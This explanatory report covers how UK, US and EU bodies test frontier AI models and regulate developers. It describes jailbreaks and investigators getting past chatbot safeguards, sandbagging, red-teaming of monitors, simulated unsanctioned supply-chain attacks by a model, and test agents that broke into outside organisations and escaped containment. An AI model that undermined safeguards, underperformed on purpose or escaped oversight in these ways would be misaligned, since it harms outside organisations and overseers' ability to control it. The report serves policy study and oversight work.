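# Cooperation between Governments and AI Companies on Security Testing and Transparency for Frontier Models

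## What is tested, who tests it, and how the arrangements began

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so its intended use is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Laws define the category more precisely, by the computing power used in training, the company's revenue or what the model can do. The companies that train these models are called developers, and the best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

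Since 2023, governments have tested some frontier models, usually with the developer's consent and often before public release. Governments mainly want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether the protections against such misuse work.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the result of a capability test called Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the computer network of a fictional company. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and had no human help. AISI had spent five months building the test, and the models solved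 it the first time it was used.

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks, because it wanted to measure ability, not willingness. The network also had no human defenders. AISI says its simulated networks usually lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a success there does not show that a model would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI nevertheless called its result a lower bound on the models' ability, because they had behaved in new ways that suggested they could do more.

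A safeguard test measures whether protections against misuse hold up when someone deliberately tries to defeat them. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, tried to get four chatbots to help plan a terrorist attack without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four products resisted somewhat by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around these measures every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing.

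MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support a ranking of the products. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. The test therefore showed that the protections can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often they fail or how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found elsewhere.

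Developers also test their own safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. These figures cover only the jailbreaks in OpenAI's own collection, so an attacker could still get through with a single jailbreak that the collection lacks.

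Judging the risk from a model takes both kinds of result. A chatbot that can be tricked every time does little harm if it is bad at hacking, but a model that can take over a company's network becomes a serious problem once somebody finds a way past its refusals.

Testers have also begun to study what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such findings about a model's tendencies are more relevant to the risk of losing control of a system than to the risk of misuse.

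### From training to later updates

What an outsider can learn depends on when they arrive.

During training the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a tester with access to one can assess the model early. In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran alignment tests, which look for behaviour that departs from what people intended, on a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. Training records can also reveal things that testers would not learn from conversations with the finished model. For example, some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, and a tester can judge that safeguard far better after seeing the filter. In October 2026 AISI found that such filtering worked well in open-weight protein models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its effect might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that a user can carry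 out after the download.

Next, the developer's own staff use the model internally before any customer sees it, sometimes with access to valuable systems. An outside tester at this stage could find out whether the model oversteps its instructions and whether the company would notice. The GPT-6 Astra system card, the document OpenAI published with the model, describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it, followed by monitoring of everything it does, including its written reasoning. AISI has tested frontier companies' internal monitors by attacking them, and published early lessons in July 2026. Such testing is still new, and the voluntary agreements between governments and developers mostly concern the weeks before public release.

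In a limited release, selected customers or partners receive a near-final version of the product. Testers can now try the protections roughly as users will meet them, but the developer may still change them, so even a sound test may not describe the product that is finally released. In April 2026, for example, AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, meaning one that defeats the safeguards across a range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports.

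Once a model is public, testers no longer need the developer's permission. Anyone with an account can do what GAO did, and usage data and incident reports begin to show what people attempt in practice. If the model is open-weight, anyone, including testers, can also remove the safeguards without the developer's help. The US government's testing centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026.

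Developers keep changing closed models after release, and each change makes earlier test results less reliable. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra to check that earlier fixes still work. Even an unchanged model can be more capable than its first test suggested. The AI Security Institute has found that standard evaluations limit the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and that raising the limit changes the measured capability.

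### How much a tester gets to see

The lowest level of access is the chat window or API that customers use. It suits safeguard tests because an attacker would face the same interface. It is nearly useless for capability tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

Testing a version with the safeguards reduced or removed solves that problem, and AISI's Zero Energy result depended on such a version. Only the developer of a closed model can supply one, which is the main reason serious capability testing before release requires the company's cooperation.

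The deepest level of access covers the model's internal workings, its training records and the staff who built it. A model that does badly on a dangerous task may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The two can look identical from the answers alone. In 2025 AISI ran an exercise to compare ten methods of telling them apart. A tester who can read the model's unedited reasoning, or ask an engineer what happened in training, has more evidence. Evaluators who keep this access over time, instead of getting it for one test, are called embedded evaluators. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, says the companies can still limit these evaluators' access or dispense with them.

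### The testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger of the two main government testers. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the leading models. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

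Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and found that in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

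Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. By contrast, the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers to demand information and to evaluate models itself. The Office also supervises the duties that the Act places on providers of general-purpose models.

Evaluators outside government include non-profits such as METR, a Californian research organisation best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Commercial firms do similar work, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI in Britain, and Irregular, which specialises in security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

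### Bletchley Park and the change of names

Both government institutes date from the weeks around the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate models. The summit closed on 2 November with an understanding that governments would work with developers to test models before and after deployment, and would share results with other countries where relevant (UKAuthority, *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*).

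The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), included endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and named a new US AI Safety Institute as a partner. Leading developers separately made voluntary safety promises to governments in 2023 and again in 2024.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, said that it would not act as a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions or aim to declare any particular system "safe". This was partly because evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or confirm that its safeguards worked. By early February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. In April the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, and before the end of the year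 they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the work would not change. The stated scope did narrow slightly, since the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. But the institute has kept some of its broader interests, and has since published studies of AI persuasion and of what chatbots tell voters.

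The American change came with sharper language. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that its AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition, whereas FedScoop judged the body's main role to be more or less the same. The statement's list of tasks partly supports both views. CAISI continued testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, but it was also given the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

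Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The duties listed on NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word.

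### Why each side needs the other

Only the developer has the model before release. Governments know things about weapons programmes and hostile states that they cannot share with a company, and for that reason the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could run national-security evaluations. Cooperation also gives developers an intermediary, since a public institute can pass on warnings that competition law and worries about intellectual property keep rivals from giving each other. The government gets advance notice of upcoming models and a check on company test results that it could not otherwise verify.

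Developers and testers have different interests in the timing of tests and the control of information. Each week of testing can delay a product, and a developer has reason to protect the details of how it built the model and to prefer its own wording of a bad result. Testers want to start early, have more time to test and remain free to warn others.

Governments have mixed motives too. In the press release that renamed AISI, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, which made it a prospective customer of a company whose models it tests. In the United States, Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI during a legal dispute with the US government, after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk.

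A developer's willingness does not guarantee access either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked the leading companies in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI had no legal power to insist on access, and regained it after 17 days.

There are three main views on how to organise this work. Supporters of voluntary testing want government agencies to examine models by agreement, because they expect developers to share more, and sooner, with a technical partner than with a regulator. Supporters of legal duties want statutes that require testing and disclosure, because a company or a government can stop cooperating voluntarily at any time. Others want independent evaluators to work inside the companies, with continuing access to staff, internal models and records,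 because they think a short test of a nearly finished product is too late and doesn't reveal enough.

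## The case for voluntary testing by government agencies

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it suits models that change quickly. A government agency and a developer can sign an agreement without waiting for a legislature, and can rewrite it when a new model has unexpected abilities. CAISI's short history gives this argument some support. In June 2025 its mandate was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By May 2026 its agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, a change made without a new statute. Tom's Hardware noted that month that the centre still had no permanent legal standing.

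Supporters also value the secret knowledge that officials bring to a test. An agency that knows which step in making a weapon most people fail at can't put that in a public rule, but it can use it in a classified test and tell the developer how its model did. They also expect developers to be more open with a tester that can't fine them, because handing over a model without safeguards and letting engineers talk about their worries is riskier when the agency is also collecting evidence for a penalty.

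Licensing could also hurt domestic companies, because developers would have to wait for permission and an understaffed agency could delay a release while foreign rivals carried on. This concern is central to the Trump administration's case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the executive order of June 2026, presents voluntary cooperation as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Some on the American right think even voluntary cooperation is too burdensome. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) warned that a 30-day review would give China more time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them.

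The Trump administration revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office and only later took up testing. Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' commentary, attributes the shift to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This helps explain why the newer American process covers only cyber capabilities.

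### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. Both companies later renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

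Under the announced terms, CAISI may evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out related research. By the time of the announcement, it had completed 40-odd evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security.

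CAISI has also tried to address developers' worries about confidentiality. In March 2026, it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no duty to publish and no consequence for a developer that ignores a finding. CAISI described one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" but did not say how many of the 40 evaluations had led to one. The number is therefore evidence that companies hand over their models, but little evidence of what developers do with the findings.

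Meta was not among the five companies, so Tom's Hardware's conclusion that every major American frontier developer was now taking part holds only if Meta is not counted as one. It is unclear whether any developer has joined since. The centre has also made other kinds of partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The test does not give the government access to another developer's models.

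The lack of a statute also means that officials can weaken the centre, as well as improve it, without a vote in Congress. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

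### AISI's access

AISI cannot compel access either, but it has far more money than CAISI. A budget comparison reported by ABC News implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. Developers that cooperate get skilled testing in return. For example, AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could then work on fixing.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, defended the arrangement in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps." AISI sees many of the most important models, including GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it cannot count on seeing any particular one. De Zoete acknowledged in the letter that it did not have Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic had said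 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, apparently in line with the White House's request that American agencies go first.

A legal right of access would perhaps not have helped much, since the companies and their models are in the United States and the request came from their own government. A British institute would struggle to use such a power abroad, so goodwill may be more useful to it, but that goodwill has to come from Washington as well as from the companies.

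### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abandoning a planned signing in May. The three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Department of Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

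These departments must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI therefore has at most an advisory role in designing the new process, although a month earlier it had described itself as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

The departments must build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Read strictly, the order's wording could mean that the director determines only where the threshold lies, not whether a given model has passed it, but critics of the order take it to cover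 both. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see their own results.

The departments must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release, although news reports often confuse the two. The order sets conditions on the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure.

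A separate part of the order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep different groups' scans of the same software from conflicting, confirm the flaws they find and coordinate the patches. The White House announced it, under the name GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explained that participation is voluntary and that the clearinghouse leaves the testing process unchanged. It also warned companies that the core legal protections for sharing information about flaws would lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them.

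Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't claim that the section gives them such a power, but Congress can still create one, and agencies keep the powers they already hold under other laws, such as export controls. This makes the clause narrower than a prohibition on licensing, which is what some lawyers call it.

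### How one model would go through the process

A hypothetical developer is close to finishing a model called Heron. On 1 October 2026 it offers Heron to the government for the classified benchmark, and on 12 October it learns that the NSA's director considers Heron a covered frontier model. If Heron had fallen below the threshold, the process would have ended there, but CAISI could still have tested the model under its own agreement, including for the biological and chemical risks that the order leaves out.

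The developer plans to give Heron to its trusted partners on 18 November, so government access can begin on 19 October. During those 30 days, the agencies test what Heron can do and look for weaknesses in their own systems that it might expose. Officials and the developer also settle the list of partners, which might include a community bank, a group of rural hospitals and a local utility, since the order lists all three as examples of infrastructure that needs help.

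On 18 November the partners receive Heron and start searching their own software for flaws. The bank finds one in a program that thousands of other companies also use. It reports the flaw to GOLD EAGLE, which confirms it and coordinates a patch. The developer opens Heron to the public on 9 December. It chose the date itself, because the order sets no interval between the partner and public releases.

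Suppose that on 10 November the agencies discover that Heron can take over the control systems of a power grid. They can warn the developer, ask for a delay and hurry to protect the grid, but the order gives them no power to forbid the release. It also sets no penalty for a developer that never offers its model.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave the departments 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the framework, and they appear to have met that deadline. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official confirmed this to CBS News and added that a meeting with industry would follow on Tuesday, 4 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

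Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish its AI framework and would give details only to companies in the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Nvidia staff took part in the meetings. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

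CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

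On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy an index of the records it was withholding. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to a summary by the small news site Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

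Those messages are the best public evidence that the process is in use. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government began clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. Supporters can fairly cite this as an example of speed, but it also means the first clearances came before the rules were complete.

What is known about the seven-page framework comes mostly from leaks. The Blaze, citing Axios, reports that the framework covers closed models but exempts open-source ones, and that it limits how a developer's own staff can use a model during the 30-day review. Neither point appears in the order, and a second-hand account of a leak deserves some caution. If the exemption is real, it is a large one. A developer can restrict a closed model after discovering a problem but cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release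 matters more for open-weight models.

The White House has replied that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast to everyone." There is an obvious reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass, or to fail, a test it had seen. That reason applies less clearly to the terms on which a company takes part.

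### One agency as both standard-setter and judge

The secrecy would matter less if someone outside the process could check the results, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that nobody can. On its reading, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It also objects that without criteria for trusted partners, nobody can assess whether a company deserves early access to a powerful model.

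It proposed a remedy for each problem. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, would appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

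The best reply is that the NSA's decision has low stakes. The review of a covered model lasts at most 30 days, the developer can decline it, and the director has to consult other officials before deciding. Adding an assessor would take time and expose the most sensitive tests to more people. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges these drawbacks but considers them manageable, because these centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

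The reply works better when the NSA wrongly labels a harmless model as covered, because the developer then has every reason to complain. If the benchmark instead misses a dangerous ability, the developer gets a faster release and has little reason to question the result, and nobody else can see the test. An outside assessor would be most useful in that case.

The centres proposed as assessors do not depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. Carnegie Mellon's centre is already helping to build the GOLD EAGLE platform, according to *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 ‘골드이글’ 출범*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Such an assessor could probably spot a badly designed test but would be less able to resist political pressure over a result.

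The proposal for published criteria is easier to defend. Bot Mutiny reports that the government justified withholding the partners' names by saying that they came from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing partners.

Neither remedy would give the agencies more staff. CISA has a part in both the benchmark and the clearinghouse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the agency has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. Voluntary testing avoids the queue that an understaffed licensing office would create, but an understaffed agency may miss problems in the models it tests.

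### How voluntary the process is

Some critics doubt that developers are really free to refuse. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration now decides, without legislation, whose models reach the market and who may use them. But the order's text gives officials no power to block a release and leaves partners to be chosen collaboratively.

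Events outside the order make the criticism more plausible. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in July that the government had used an export-control directive to temporarily bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and had pressed OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Anthropic had also had a dispute with the Pentagon. A developer considering declining a review knows that the same government can restrict its exports and cancel its contracts.

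This weakens one of the main arguments for the voluntary approach. If companies cooperate because they fear what officials might otherwise do, they have less reason to be frank, and they lack the protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. This doesn't mean every review involves pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, well before these disputes, and developers benefit from expert testing that does not expose their secrets.

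Protect Democracy also asked the government for records that identify the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny reports that the government cited only one document, a draft of an executive order dated 24 May 2026, and withheld it.

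## The case for testing and disclosure required by law

Supporters of legal duties first argue that voluntary cooperation can easily stop. In September 2026, AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days and had no rule to invoke. When a statute requires disclosure, a company that withholds information breaks the law, and an official who wants to end the duty has to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

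They also argue that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and one gets a worrying test result. If it spends six weeks investigating, its rival wins the customers, and the public is no safer because the rival's model is on sale anyway. A law that makes both companies run the same tests removes that disadvantage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that EU officials have made a version of this argument, warning that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without enough safety testing.

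The people at risk often have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, more than 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not inspect the test beforehand and had no say in how OpenAI contained it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar events from its own tests.

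The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed laws requiring some of what this argument calls for. Some campaigners also want developers to have to obtain a licence before releasing a model, but none of the four requires one.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause harm across the whole EU. Article 51, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic.

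Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives these providers four duties:

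- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers who release a model under an open licence still have these duties, as the news site Arab48 noted in October 2026. The American framework for voluntary testing, by contrast, reportedly leaves out open-source models.

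Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define "state of the art" or "undue delay". Independent experts filled in much of the detail in a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns systemic risk, and the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as relevant to a small number of providers.

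This chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The public is entitled only to summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also contains the EU's main rule on outside testing. It calls on signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to the company's own staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, but Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without mentioning outsiders.

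A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because there are few evaluators, but it makes the strength of the rule depend on how hard a company looks for one.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators need to test capabilities.

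OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Meta is still subject to the Act, but because it has not made the Code's detailed commitments, the AI Office has to judge its compliance against the Act's much vaguer language.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

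The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model and test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the most serious cases it can restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

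The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. In daily practice, the EU system therefore looks more like the voluntary one than its critics or supporters tend to suggest. The difference is that the EU regulator can use those formal powers if talks fail.

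The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

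The Commission's tone hardened in September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also raised the possibility of a model recall, which the Commission had not previously done in public over specific incidents.

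The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The panel has 60 independent experts and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

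On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

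Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. That is a poor result for a mandatory reporting system in its first months. One explanation she offered, which doesn't involve concealment, is that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even when the law requires them to report.

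By late November the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other groups urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

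That capacity is limited. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The summer's incidents have also exposed a dispute over the Act's scope. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a company's test environment. If they are right, the EU's rules don't apply to the incidents that have caused the most alarm.

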